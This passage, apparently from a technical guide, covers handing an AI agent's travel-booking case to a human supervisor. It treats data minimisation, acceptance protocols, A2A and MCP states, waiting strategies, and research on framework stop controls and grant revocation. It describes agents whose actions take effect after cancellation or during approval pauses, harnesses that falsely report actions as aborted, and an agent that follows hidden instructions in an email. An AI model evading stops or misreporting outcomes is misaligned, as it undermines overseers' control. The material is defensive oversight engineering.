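If another firm runs the evening agent purely on the travel company's instructions, that firm is a processor. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the firm to documented instructions, and the firm must delete or return the data when its service ends. It also needs the travel company's authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as the supplier of its language model. If the firm uses the conversations for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

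The hotel normally decides how to run its guest records, so it would be a separate controller with its own duties to the guests. The travel company can't direct the hotel as it would a processor, so its most dependable protection is to leave data out of the email. A payments service may be both, probably acting as a processor when it executes the refund and as a controller when it carries out legally required fraud checks.

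### The travel case, field by field

The supervisor, the payments service and the hotel need different versions of the case. In this table, "on request" means the item stays in the company's system and the supervisor can open it.

| Item | Supervisor | Payments service | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Copy | Only if the payment requires it | Copy |
| Customer's phone number | Copy, for the 17:00 call | No | Only if the customer agrees |
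| Booking and refund amount | Copy | Copy | No |
| Original card | On request, last four digits | Reference to the original payment | No |
| Evidence for the 1,200 dollars | Short summary, documents on request | No | No |
| Supervisor's approval | She creates it | Copy | No |
| Room hold and arrival time | Copy | No | Copy |
| Mother's mobility | "No stairs" | No | "No stairs" |
| Mother's surgery | On request, if the case turns on it | No | No |
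| Last year's complaint | No | No | No |
| Full conversation | On request until the case closes | No | No |

If the payments service took the original payment, it already has the card details, so the handoff can refer to that payment without including the card number. The service also doesn't need the evidence for the refund, which the supervisor has already judged.

The hotel's column needs the most care because it concerns two people. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes an agent that discloses too much about its user from one that discloses information about others, including people travelling with the user. The customer may be happy to tell the hotel about their mother's operation to get a better room, but their mother might not be. Asking for "no stairs" gets the same room without revealing which guest needs it or why. If the hotel has to register passports, the guests can show them at check-in.

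### Copy everything, or let the receiver ask?

Filtering may remove something that the receiver later needs. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* warns that a receiver without a proper context package either spends time asking for more or guesses and makes errors. AWS recommends including the task, the work done, stored material and the reason for the handoff, but sets no limit on private data in the package.

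El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter on messages and shared memory in 120 of their cases. It cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% of runs, but the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the extra failures occurred where one agent legitimately needed the other's data. With so few cases, the true drop in completion could be anywhere from about one to eight percentage points.

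The loss can be smaller when software replaces exact details with coarser ones. Seeam and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in which an agent on the user's device asked a cloud model to find a medical provider. Their software kept exact identifiers on the device and sent less precise information, such as a neighbourhood instead of an address. The agent applied the exact details itself after the cloud model returned its suggestions. Leakage from the user's profile fell from 17.7% to zero, and task completion stayed close to the unprotected level with two of the three cloud models. The tests did not cover the booking that follows the search, where exact details matter more.

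Letting the receiver open data on request answers much of the objection. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes agents that store large amounts of information externally and carry only short references to it, mainly to save space. The same method lets the supervisor receive "fare rules checked, result on file" and open the document if she doubts the amount. *MNC* (2026) goes further by giving the receiver confirmation that a job is complete, or a reference through which someone else can do it, without the private reasons. If no version of the data that is safe to share would be useful enough, a trusted service does the private part of the task, or the system asks the user or declines to share.

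But a receiver can't ask for something she doesn't know exists, so the handoff should list what the company holds back without disclosing it. "Reason for room request: on file" is enough, whereas "medical note: on file" reveals that the reason is medical. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns, however, that another party can draw inferences from what an agent refuses over several messages, so checking each message separately is only a partial solution.

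How the receiver asks for data also affects how much leaks. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, across 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. Leakage rose up to threefold when the exchange grew from one turn to six. The models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. The most forthcoming one disclosed 4.7% of the items it should have withheld, yet shared only 46% of those it should have shared. These were fairly small open models, and the agents talked freely. A database request for one named field is much easier to control, so the supervisor should query the case file directly rather than question the first agent.

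Whoever takes over also needs working access before the deadline. If the supervisor's account can't open the case file at 16:55, a reference to the customer's phone number won't help her make the 17:00 call. The handoff should include a copy of whatever she needs for the next deadline, while the rest can stay in the system. The hotel can't open the company's file, so the email should include a number to call with questions about the room. The person who answers can ask the customer and their mother how much they want the hotel to know.

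## Who is in charge until the receiver accepts?

At 16:40 the agent sends the supervisor a note with the right facts, what is blocking the refund, and the customer's phone number. The supervisor's account works and her limit covers the refund. But she is on the phone with another customer and doesn't see the note. Somebody still has to make the 17:00 call.

The safest general rule is that the sender stays in charge until the receiver accepts. To apply it, the company has to divide the handoff into steps and decide what each one changes.

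| Step | What happens | Who is in charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The agent sends the case and asks the supervisor to take it | The agent |
| Acceptance | She replies that she now holds the case | The supervisor, though she can't yet be sure the agent has stopped |
| Confirmation | The agent stops, confirms this to her and reports anything that changed since the note | The supervisor, and both parties know it |
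| Loss of authority | The company withdraws the agent's permissions for the case | The supervisor, and the agent can no longer act even by mistake |

Companies can easily mistake a notification for an acceptance. The supervisor's inbox may show that she received or even opened the note, but she may have glanced at it and gone back to her call. If the agent stops as soon as the note is delivered, nobody is in charge until she accepts.

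The opposite problem occurs when the receiver takes over without confirming it. Suppose the supervisor notices the case herself at 16:50, phones a better hotel and books a room. The agent has had no reply, so at 16:55 it confirms the room it was holding, and the company pays for both.

The supervisor's acceptance could also get lost on its way to the agent, and then both would act as if they held the case. More messages don't fully solve this, because the last one can always get lost too. It is better to keep a single record of who holds each item. When the supervisor presses "accept", the holder listed in the record changes from the agent to her in one operation, and the payments service and the email scheduler check the record before they act. This works only if every service that can act on the case checks the same record.

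A receiver may accept only part of a handoff. If the supervisor takes the refund but not the call, the agent still has to make the call. A receiver may also accept late. At 17:10 the supervisor could accept a note written at 16:40 without knowing that the agent has since spoken to the customer. The case system should therefore show her what has changed since the note was written before it records her acceptance.

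### "You have the flight controls"

Pilots use a spoken version of these steps, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends in an advisory circular. That circular, *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), attributes many accidents to poor communication or misunderstandings about which pilot had control, particularly between students and instructors.

To pass control to a student, the instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends a visual check that the other person has the controls. A student who returns control follows the same procedure and keeps flying until the instructor has said, "I have the flight controls."

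The pilot giving up control knows from the reply that someone else is flying, and the pilot taking control knows from the repetition that the other pilot heard the reply. Without the repetition, a student taking control might wonder whether the instructor was still steering.

Flying magazine describes the two failures this procedure should prevent, one where neither pilot flies the aircraft and one where both try to. When both try, they may fight each other's inputs at a critical stage of the flight, according to an FAA statement quoted in Aviation Safety magazine. *You have the flight controls*, from the pilots' association AOPA, describes a practical exam in which the candidate's hands and feet crept back to the controls while the other pilot was flying. The writer concludes that both pilots must know who is *not* in control. An agent that keeps working on a case after the supervisor has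 accepted it makes the same mistake as the candidate.

The FAA has a shorter procedure for when the instructor needs to intervene. The instructor takes the controls and calmly announces it, without asking for agreement. The student must let go, because an instructor who shares the controls may not have full control of the aircraft, and the FAA notes that anxious students can be "incredibly strong". A supervisor's takeover should likewise take effect when she announces it, even if the agent hasn't confirmed. But she has to announce it, for instance by pressing a takeover button before she starts ringing hotels.

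The comparison has limits. The FAA calls the three-step exchange a proven procedure but gives no figures for how many accidents it prevents. Two pilots sit side by side and can complete the exchange in seconds, whereas a supervisor may take half an hour to answer. The agent also can't see whether she has taken over. The nearest equivalent is a software check that she can open the case and that the payments service accepts her login, though this doesn't show that she is ready to decide.

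### Passing a task to another company's agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for passing tasks between agents, including agents run by different companies. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The client requests the work, and the remote agent does it. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the client sees a description of the remote agent, an ID for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

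Suppose the travel agent asks a hotel chain's agent to find a room that the guests can reach without stairs. These are the A2A states that matter most for a handoff, with invented examples:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The request has arrived |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | It is searching for rooms |
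| Input required | It needs more information before it can continue | It asks when the guests will arrive |
| Authorization required | It needs a permission or credential before it can continue | It wants approval for a non-refundable room |
| Rejected | It has decided not to do the task | It has no access to that hotel's bookings |
| Canceled | The task ended early because of a cancellation | The customer has found a room |

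None of these states means that the remote agent has accepted responsibility for finding a room. "Submitted" is only an acknowledgement, and the agent may reject the task even after it has started work. "Working" comes closest, and the two companies could agree to treat it as acceptance. The travel agent would then remain in charge of the search until the state changed to "working".

A client can ask the remote agent to send updates to a web address. The client's server must acknowledge each update, but the acknowledgment shows only that a computer received it. The remote agent must try to deliver each update at least once and may give up after repeated failures. It may also deliver the same update twice, so the supervisor's software shouldn't treat a second copy as a new case.

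A2A also warns that a client may miss messages if it loses its connection, and forbids clients from relying on messages for critical information. Both sides therefore need a record of the acceptance that they can look up afterwards, not just a message.

Refusal is simpler because "rejected" is a final state, and a rejected task can't receive further messages. If the travel agent wants the hotel chain's agent to try again with different dates, it has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one. In the meantime, the travel agent is responsible for the search again. Its contract with the supervisor should specify this, because the A2A state describes only the hotel agent's task.

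### An approval may restart work without the client's knowledge

If the hotel chain's agent needs approval for a non-refundable room, it changes its task to "authorization required" and explains what it needs. The travel agent can give the permission itself, contact someone who can, or send a message to correct or refuse the request. If the travel agent is working on an A2A task for another agent, it can also change that task to "authorization required." The request can move up a chain of paused tasks this way until it reaches the supervisor.

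Her approval may go straight to the hotel chain's agent over a separate secure channel. This protects the credential from the agents in between, but it also lets the hotel chain's agent resume work at once without a message from the travel agent. The travel agent, still treating the search as paused, may then book a room elsewhere. For this reason, A2A recommends that clients subscribe to updates or keep checking the task.

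AGNTCY quotes a working draft of A2A that leaves the scope, duration and revocation of a supervisor's approval to the companies involved, or to an extension of the protocol. Under the draft, a change of state doesn't authorize anything by itself. Unless the companies or an extension have provided for it, an agent also may not assume that approval for one step covers later messages in the same task. If the supervisor approves one non-refundable room and the hotel then proposes a more expensive one, the agent has to ask again.

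An A2A request also has no field that names the operation, so the remote agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client names the action and the resource it applies to. The declaration could only narrow what the client was already allowed to do, since otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming to have it.

In the same article, AGNTCY promotes its own identity service, which can halt a tool call and notify a person on a registered device. The notification shows which agent is making the call, and which service and tool it is calling. The identity service then waits a short time for an answer. This gives the supervisor a specific action to approve, but the identity service does not yet issue approvals tied to a particular A2A task.

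The supervisor may also lose access to tasks that the travel agent started. A2A requires the remote agent to check the caller's authorization for every operation, including cancellation. If the travel agent started the room search under its own identity, the hotel chain's system may not recognise the supervisor's authority over it. The system should then return "task not found", even if the search is still running, so that outsiders learn nothing about other people's tasks. Before the travel agent confirms the handoff, the company needs to give the supervisor access to the agent's open tasks or forward her requests under an identity that the hotel accepts.

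Even with access, she can only request a cancellation. A2A doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, because the task may already have finished or reached a stage where the remote agent can't cancel it. The next section covers whether a successful cancellation also stops the task's effects.

### Requests for input through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a narrower way to involve a person. *Elicitation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes how a server, the program that offers the tools, can ask the user for information through the client, the software in which the agent runs. The request can be a questionnaire or, for sensitive matters such as passwords, a link to an outside page. A draft of the protocol requires clients to offer clear ways to decline and cancel. A user who agrees to open a link hasn't necessarily completed the payment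 or login behind it.

Before the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needed information sent the client a request of its own. Now, according to the protocol's change list (2026), the server responds to the agent's call with a list of the information it needs, and the client repeats the original call with the answers included.

The unfinished request therefore stays with the client. If the travel agent hands off the case before repeating the call, the supervisor must be told that the request is pending, or nobody will send the answers. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, a reference that the model includes in its next call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recommends this because the model can see the handle and pass it on. The handoff note must also include the handle and permission to use it.

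The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate mechanism for long tasks, which its maintainers have moved from the core protocol into an optional extension. The client checks on the task at intervals and can send it further input. As with A2A, this lets software wait for a person, but that person doesn't take over the customer's case by filling in a form or by declining to answer.

Zhu and Cai conclude that MCP and A2A help systems work together but don't establish trustworthy delegation. A specification defines the messages, but it can't show that a given company's software follows it or that the people behind that software will respond. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

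### What silence means

If the supervisor doesn't answer, the company could treat her silence as approval, as refusal, or as neither. Approval is the most dangerous choice, because at 17:00 the agent would pay 1,200 dollars despite the blocker, just because she was on another call. Treating silence as refusal protects the money, but a customer with a valid claim might lose a refund without anyone having reviewed the claim.

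Silence usually means only that she hasn't answered. It can trigger a fallback the agent already had permission to carry out, but it can't give the agent new authority. If the agent may confirm the room without approval, it can do so when she fails to respond, but the refund stays blocked however long she takes.

The company also has to decide how long the agent should wait, because an A2A task's status contains a state, a message and a timestamp but no deadline for a reply. Mirsky and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a personal AI assistant that manages someone's calendar and email. The user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. The assistant has to ask often enough to leave the user the decisions they wanted to keep, but not so often that it is of little use.

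Research on adjustable autonomy, in which a system varies how much it decides by itself, has produced transfer-of-control strategies. These determine who should make a decision and when control should pass to someone else. Mirsky and colleagues explain that the strategies weigh the quality of the decision against delays and coordination overhead. Extensions cover urgent decisions and actions that someone can interrupt. Mirsky and colleagues add that, for AI agents, the strategies must also account for uncertain tool results, permissions, whether an action is reversible and whether the person is available.

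### How long should the agent wait?

Suppose the supervisor could buy the customer a seat on another airline that evening. Her decision is worth 100 points on an invented scale. The agent may only confirm the room it is holding, which is worth 40 points until the hold lapses at 18:00 and nothing after that. Each minute of waiting subtracts one point.

The expected value of waiting up to a time limit is:

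E = p × (V − c × m) + (1 − p) × (F − c × T)

Here p is the chance that the supervisor answers within the limit, V the value of her decision, m her average response time when she answers, F the value of the fallback at the limit, T the limit in minutes, and c the cost per minute.

If the agent waits 20 minutes, until 17:00, there is a 60% chance of an answer, after ten minutes on average:

0.6 × (100 − 10) + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 62

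If it waits 80 minutes, until 18:00, the chance rises to 90% and the average response time to 25 minutes, but the fallback is worth nothing by then:

0.9 × (100 − 25) + 0.1 × (0 − 80) = 59.5

Both are better than confirming the room at once, which is worth 40, and the shorter wait is slightly better than the longer one. If waiting costs only half a point per minute, the order reverses:

0.6 × (100 − 5) + 0.4 × (40 − 10) = 69

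0.9 × (100 − 12.5) + 0.1 × (0 − 40) = 74.75

The two limits are equally good if each minute of waiting counts as a loss of about 0.85 points. A minute could easily count for less than that to a customer who is comfortable at home and more to one standing in a closed terminal, so a single waiting time for all cases would often be wrong.

The longer wait has an avoidable flaw, which is that the agent lets the room hold lapse. If it stops waiting at 17:55 and confirms the room, the fallback is still worth 40 points. Assume that the supervisor would not have answered in the last five minutes anyway, so the other figures stay the same. At the original cost of one point per minute, the result is:

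0.9 × (100 − 25) + 0.1 × (40 − 75) = 64

This is better than stopping at 17:00. The time limit should therefore leave enough time to carry out the fallback before it expires.

A second supervisor can help more. Suppose the agent offers her the case at 17:00 if the first supervisor hasn't answered, and she also has a 60% chance of answering within 20 minutes, after ten minutes on average. The second attempt is then worth 62 points by itself, minus the 20 minutes already lost:

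0.6 × (100 − 10) + 0.4 × (62 − 20) = 70.8

But if a storm has stranded hundreds of passengers, the second supervisor is probably busy for the same reason as the first. If she has only a 30% chance of answering, the total falls to 62.4, barely more than without her. A useful next receiver is someone likely to be free when the first isn't, such as a supervisor in another city.

The company can estimate response times from its records, preferably with a separate estimate for busy days. The other numbers are harder to estimate. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor's decision is worth as much at 17:50 as at 16:45. If the last seats sell out in the meantime, the decision is worth less, and the agent should stop waiting sooner.

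### What the agent may do in the meantime

The contract has to turn this reasoning into instructions that software can follow. It needs a deadline for the answer, an interim holder, a list of actions that the interim holder may take, and the next receiver. In the travel case, the agent could follow this timetable as long as nobody accepts:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 16:40 | Offer the case to the duty supervisor and remain in charge |
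| 16:55 | Call the customer, as promised, and explain that a decision is pending |
| 17:00 | Withdraw the first offer and offer the case to the second supervisor |
| 17:25 | Check whether the 17:30 email to the hotel is still correct, and stop it if not |
| 17:55 | Confirm the held room |

The refund stays blocked throughout and still needs a receiver after 17:55, because confirming the room doesn't settle what the company owes the customer.

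The agent withdraws the first offer at 17:00 so that the two supervisors can't both accept. The company might ask both at once to save time, but then each could assume that the other will take the case. If it did, it would need to make the first acceptance close the offer and keep the agent in charge until one of them accepts.

Good interim actions keep the supervisor's options open. The agent might ask the hotel to extend the hold or tell the customer when to expect news. It shouldn't buy a non-refundable room at 16:45 just because its limit allows it, because that would make much of her decision for her. The fallback at 17:55 does decide something for her, so the company has to approve it in advance.

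The agent's permissions also have to last through the wait. A 15-minute token would expire at 16:55, just when the agent has to call the customer. But the agent doesn't need full access to the case for the interim actions. The company could revoke its permission to issue refunds at 16:40 and still let it make the call, stop the email and confirm the room.

The rule that the sender stays in charge has an exception. A pilot handing over the controls can normally keep flying, but an agent may be handing off the case because it has failed repeatedly or followed a hidden instruction in an email. Leaving that agent in charge could do more harm than leaving no one in charge. The company should then stop the agent immediately and have another interim holder, such as a team lead who receives every case of this kind. If no person is available at once, simple software that only extends the hold and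 sends the customer a fixed message may be safer than the agent.

### How control returns to the agent

After the supervisor approves the refund, she may want the agent to finish the case. If the agent only asked for approval, it still has the case and can continue. If she accepted the whole case, she remains in charge until the agent accepts it back. She may think she has only approved a payment while the agent waits for her to make the next decision, so the acceptance button should show whether she is approving the refund or taking over the case.

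The return goes through the same steps as the original handoff. The supervisor offers the case and stays in charge. The agent checks what has changed and whether it has permission for the remaining work, then accepts. The agent acts only after she confirms. A closed browser window or ten minutes without activity shouldn't count as a return, because she may be on the phone to the hotel.

The agent also needs an account of what she did, so that it doesn't resume a plan that her decisions have made obsolete. It shouldn't automatically regain its earlier permissions, because the company may have ended them for good reason and the remaining work may need fewer of them.

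With A2A, the return may also require a new task, because the original can't accept further messages if the supervisor had it cancelled. The new task can refer to the old one and stay in the same conversation, but under the working draft it would be unsafe to assume that an approval attached to the old task still applies. The agent should look up the approval again before it sends any request to the payments service.

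The supervisor's shift ends at 18:00. If the agent can't accept the case by then, perhaps because nobody has renewed its permission, she has to offer the case to the evening supervisor. She remains in charge until he accepts, even if she has logged off.

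## When does the agent's own authority really end?

Suppose the supervisor accepts the travel case at 17:10 and presses a stop button. The screen shows that the agent has stopped. But the email to the hotel is still in the scheduler, and the agent may have been ordering a taxi when she pressed the button. Before she makes her own arrangements, she needs to know whether anything the agent started can still take effect.

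Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent and provides controls for pausing, cancelling and limiting its work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the controls in six open-source frameworks do what their names suggest. Khan sets four conditions for a true stop:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| The agent pauses for approval | None of the run's restricted actions takes effect before the decision |
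| A person rejects an action | That action never takes effect |
| The run resumes | Each action takes effect at most once |
| Someone cancels the run, or its time runs out | Once the caller learns of the stop, no further action takes effect |

An action takes effect when the tool performing it can no longer undo it on its own, for instance when it hands over an email for delivery. An agent that keeps computing after a stop therefore doesn't break the conditions, as long as it changes nothing outside itself.

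The frameworks don't formally specify these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and advice to developers, and leaves open whether each failure is an error or a deliberate design choice. A supervisor who relies on the word "stopped" has the same problem in either case.

### One branch waits while another acts

Agents often work on several things at once. Suppose the travel agent asks the supervisor to approve a new hotel while a parallel branch cancels the old room. The request pauses only its own branch, so the old room has already been cancelled by the time she rejects the new hotel.

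Khan tested for this without a language model, using a small program in which one branch asked for approval and another performed an action. A log recorded when the action took place. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the second branch acted while the first waited for approval. The sixth, CrewAI, asks a person for feedback only after the tool has run. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred.

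| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
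| CrewAI | No advance approval | Not tested | Yes | The caller has to wait past the limit, and the action still happens |

A faster supervisor couldn't have saved the room, because in every failed case the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could reject it.

An action's place in the workflow affects whether it takes effect during the pause for approval. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 actions placed after the approval. At least in LangGraph, a developer can therefore keep the old room booked during the pause by making its cancellation depend on the approval of the new hotel.

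### Actions that happen twice

When a LangGraph run resumes after an approval, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens again. If the travel agent ordered a taxi and then asked about the hotel in the same step, it would order a second taxi once the supervisor approved. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, but the supervisor is unlikely to have read it.

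Three other frameworks avoided the repetition by keeping a record of completed work. Khan also tested Temporal, a system that lets long-running programs survive crashes, as a possible remedy. It avoided the repetition in the same way, but still let one branch act while another waited for approval. Temporal's documentation never suggests that it would prevent this.

A crash can also cause duplicate actions. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph where a crash at the same point repeated an action on one computer but not on another, depending on which of two records the software saved first. Other developers reproduced the duplicate action on different machines. A company could therefore test a handoff successfully on its own computers and still see duplicate actions elsewhere.

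### Actions that land after a stop

Cancelling a run may only make the main program stop waiting. A tool on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs independently, can still complete its action. The supervisor sees the same stop button whether or not the tool stops. In all five Python frameworks, tools on separate threads completed their actions after the run was cancelled. Three of the frameworks did stop tools written in a way that Python could interrupt, but LangGraph.js couldn't stop an equivalent tool in JavaScript.

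A time limit has a similar weakness, because the action may still take place after the caller has been told that time is up. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids one version of this problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the difficulty while building the agent.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in Joshi's own harness. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect in all three attempts. Three attempts with one program are little evidence of how common the failure is, but they show how a false report reaches whoever takes over. If the supervisor reads that the agent's taxi order was "aborted", she may well order another taxi.

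The record therefore needs to distinguish an action that never started from one whose result is unknown. After a crash, Joshi's harness marks an interrupted action "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Joshi also warns that a harness may report a stop to the model as a refusal. If the supervisor's stop closes the open refund request and the log shows "denied", the evening agent could tell the customer that the company has rejected the refund, even though the supervisor never considered it.

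### How often would this happen?

Khan connected four language models to LangGraph to test whether they produce the parallel plans that cause trouble. Each model ran each of three tasks 100 times. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a sensitive action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, and DeepSeek's model for none.

Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to provoke such plans. The test also placed the approval and the sensitive action on separate branches. This made the failure almost certain once a model requested the action together with a harmless lookup, and it happened every time. The 215 runs therefore measure how often these models combined the two requests on these tasks, and newer models may plan differently.

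On ordinary tasks, the models mostly requested one change at a time. Khan used an existing benchmark of retail and airline customer service, and recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools. In 71 of these turns, a model requested at least one change that a company might want to control. Unlike the models in the first test, neither model combined such a change with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

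How an agent requests changes seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of job with two independent changes, such as releasing new software and notifying colleagues, it requested both changes together in all 500 runs. Such cases are fairly common in travel, since 15 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. An agent asked to refund a ticket and cancel a room could easily do both at once.

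Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 that directly describe a failed stop, pause or resumption. Six concern repeated work, five concern several approvals pending in parallel, and two concern runs that continued after cancellation. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. Khan suggests that users may not have noticed this failure, but it may also be rare. Nobody knows how many runs took place without a report, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 13 cases. One of the related reports that Khan didn't count describes a handoff that repeated an approved call when the run resumed.

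### A gate in front of every action

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Each action has a label for the run and another for the action itself, such as "taxi for this booking". The gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
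3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The agent's branches can still race each other, but now only to submit requests. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate, no action took effect during the pause. In a small test on the customer-service benchmark, the gate let through all 20 legitimate changes, with a typical delay of about a millisecond. Khan also checked the gate's core logic with formal methods, which exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed.

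Joshi describes a case in which a person clicks "Allow" on an old request after the run has stopped, and the step goes ahead. The gate would also prevent this, because the run is no longer active. If the gate is unavailable, the agent's tools must not act. This protects the company from an unwanted refund but may delay one that the supervisor has approved.

Once the supervisor cancels the agent's run, the gate blocks everything under that run, so she needs a new run for her own actions. But the gate detects duplicates only within a run. If the agent's taxi order went through at 17:09 and she submits the same order under the new run at 17:12, the gate will release that one too. To prevent a second booking, the receiver needs the list of actions the gate has already released, or the taxi company has to detect the duplicate.

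The gate also can't recall an action it has released or control a tool that bypasses it. Khan shows how the operating system can block a tool's other network connections, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unnoticed. A travel company can do this on its own computers, but not on a hotel chain's.

### Cancelled, revoked and ended, but still able to act

Authority is harder to end when it has spread across several companies' systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which every usual sign of a successful stop is misleading. Much the same happens at the travel company.

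The agent and the company's business-travel desk share a booking worker, a program that carries out queued jobs. Before the handoff, the agent reserves a room and queues a message telling the worker to turn the reservation into a paid booking. At 17:10 the company successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its process has ended. At 17:20 the worker reaches the message and pays for the room.

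| What the company sees | What it knows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | Work behind the task may continue |
| The token no longer works | Its issuer has withdrawn it | Other tokens derived from it may still work, and services may complete jobs they have already accepted |
| The agent's process has ended | One program has stopped | Queued jobs, scheduled messages and reservations remain |

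The same applies to a successful cancellation through A2A or MCP. Cancellation is cooperative in both protocols, and neither guarantees that all the underlying work has stopped. If the hotel chain's agent changes its task to "canceled", the supervisor still has to find out whether the chain's booking system has charged for a room.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment, but it would also stop bookings for unrelated business travellers. Leaving it running would preserve those bookings but let the agent's message through, so the company has to separate the jobs by the authority behind them.

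### Closing a grant step by step

Zhu and Wang's method follows one grant, the original permission from which an agent's tokens, tasks and other permissions derive. For the booking worker, the steps are:

1. The company ends the old grant and records this permanently. From then on, nobody may issue, pass on or widen a permission under it. The same record lists the systems to check and the messages still in transit.
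2. Each provider sets up a barrier that refuses new effects under the old grant. The worker's payment system must check the grant when it pays, even if the message entered the queue earlier.
3. The company accounts for every message in transit. Each one must end up refused, expired, or accepted as part of a job that the receiving system has listed.
4. Work with its own independent authorisation moves to that other grant. A business trip that the travel desk has separately approved can continue under the desk's grant.

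The first step alone doesn't stop the 17:20 payment, because the agent queued the message while it still had permission. Between the first and second steps, a provider may also accept an action that it would refuse a minute later. That action can stand, but the provider must issue a receipt showing that it accepted it before its barrier. Each provider relies on the order of events in its own log, since the company's log and the hotel's log don't share one sequence.

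Messages in transit need separate treatment because every system can look empty while a message is on its way. For example, a message may have left the company's outgoing queue but not yet reached the hotel's incoming queue. Zhu and Wang therefore match messages by unique identifiers, since comparing totals could miss a lost message if another had arrived twice.

In the fourth step, work can move only if the other grant is sufficient by itself and still valid. If a booking needed approval from both customer service and the business-travel desk, it stops when either approval ends. A valid move covers only the remaining work, with the same content and limits. Changing the booking requires a new authorisation.

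Each provider then signs a report on its part, and a separate program compares the reports. The signature shows who made the report, but the company still has to trust that the provider's system runs the checks the provider claims it does.

### Closed, not closed or cannot tell

The comparison has three possible verdicts. "Closed" means every listed system refuses new effects under the old grant and the company can account for everything accepted earlier. "Not closed" means there is evidence that something is still active, such as the message to the booking worker. "Cannot tell" means evidence is missing or contradictory and nothing is known to be active.

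A known problem takes priority over missing information. If the hotel email is still queued and the payments service doesn't respond, the verdict is "not closed" rather than "cannot tell". Waiting doesn't improve a verdict, so "cannot tell" doesn't become "closed" after an hour without an answer from the payments service.

"Closed" does not mean that the customer's problem is solved. The family may still have nowhere to sleep, and the booking worker may be busy with other trips. A room the agent paid for before the barrier remains paid for, and the company has to ask the hotel separately for a refund.

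Zhu and Wang tested the method with 17 prepared cases. In the most informative cases, a worker process had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it.

| What the company did | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Only cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Ended the grant, but set up no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Ended the grant and set up a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

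The barrier also held after a restart and against a process with outdated information. In other cases, the result was "not closed" when a job was unfinished or a message was in transit, and "cannot tell" when the system exposed too little information. All 17 cases ended as expected. A second program with its own rules produced the same results in every case and rejected 44 falsified records.

These tests involved no real provider. The actions were entries in a local file, and most situations occurred only once or twice. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that a hotel or payments company could supply the necessary evidence. Zhu and Wang also prove that the method never wrongly reports "closed", but the proof depends on several assumptions.

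The hardest assumption to meet is that the company has registered every path by which the old grant could cause an effect. A listed hotel system that can't be checked gives the verdict "cannot tell", but if the company forgets to list the system, the verdict may be "closed" while the system still accepts bookings. Suppose the supervisor once signed the agent in to the hotel's website, and the browser session is still open. Neither the company's token list nor its queue would show that session, so someone has to register it when the agent receives it. Ding and colleagues also warn that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to end.

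### Credentials that expire unless renewed

A company can limit the damage from a missed stop message by giving the agent a credential that expires unless another system keeps renewing it. Engineers call the regular renewal a heartbeat. For example, the travel company's case system could renew a five-minute credential as long as its record names the agent as the case holder. Renewal stops as soon as the supervisor accepts, even if the agent has lost its connection and never receives the stop message.

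The agent may still be able to act for a short time:

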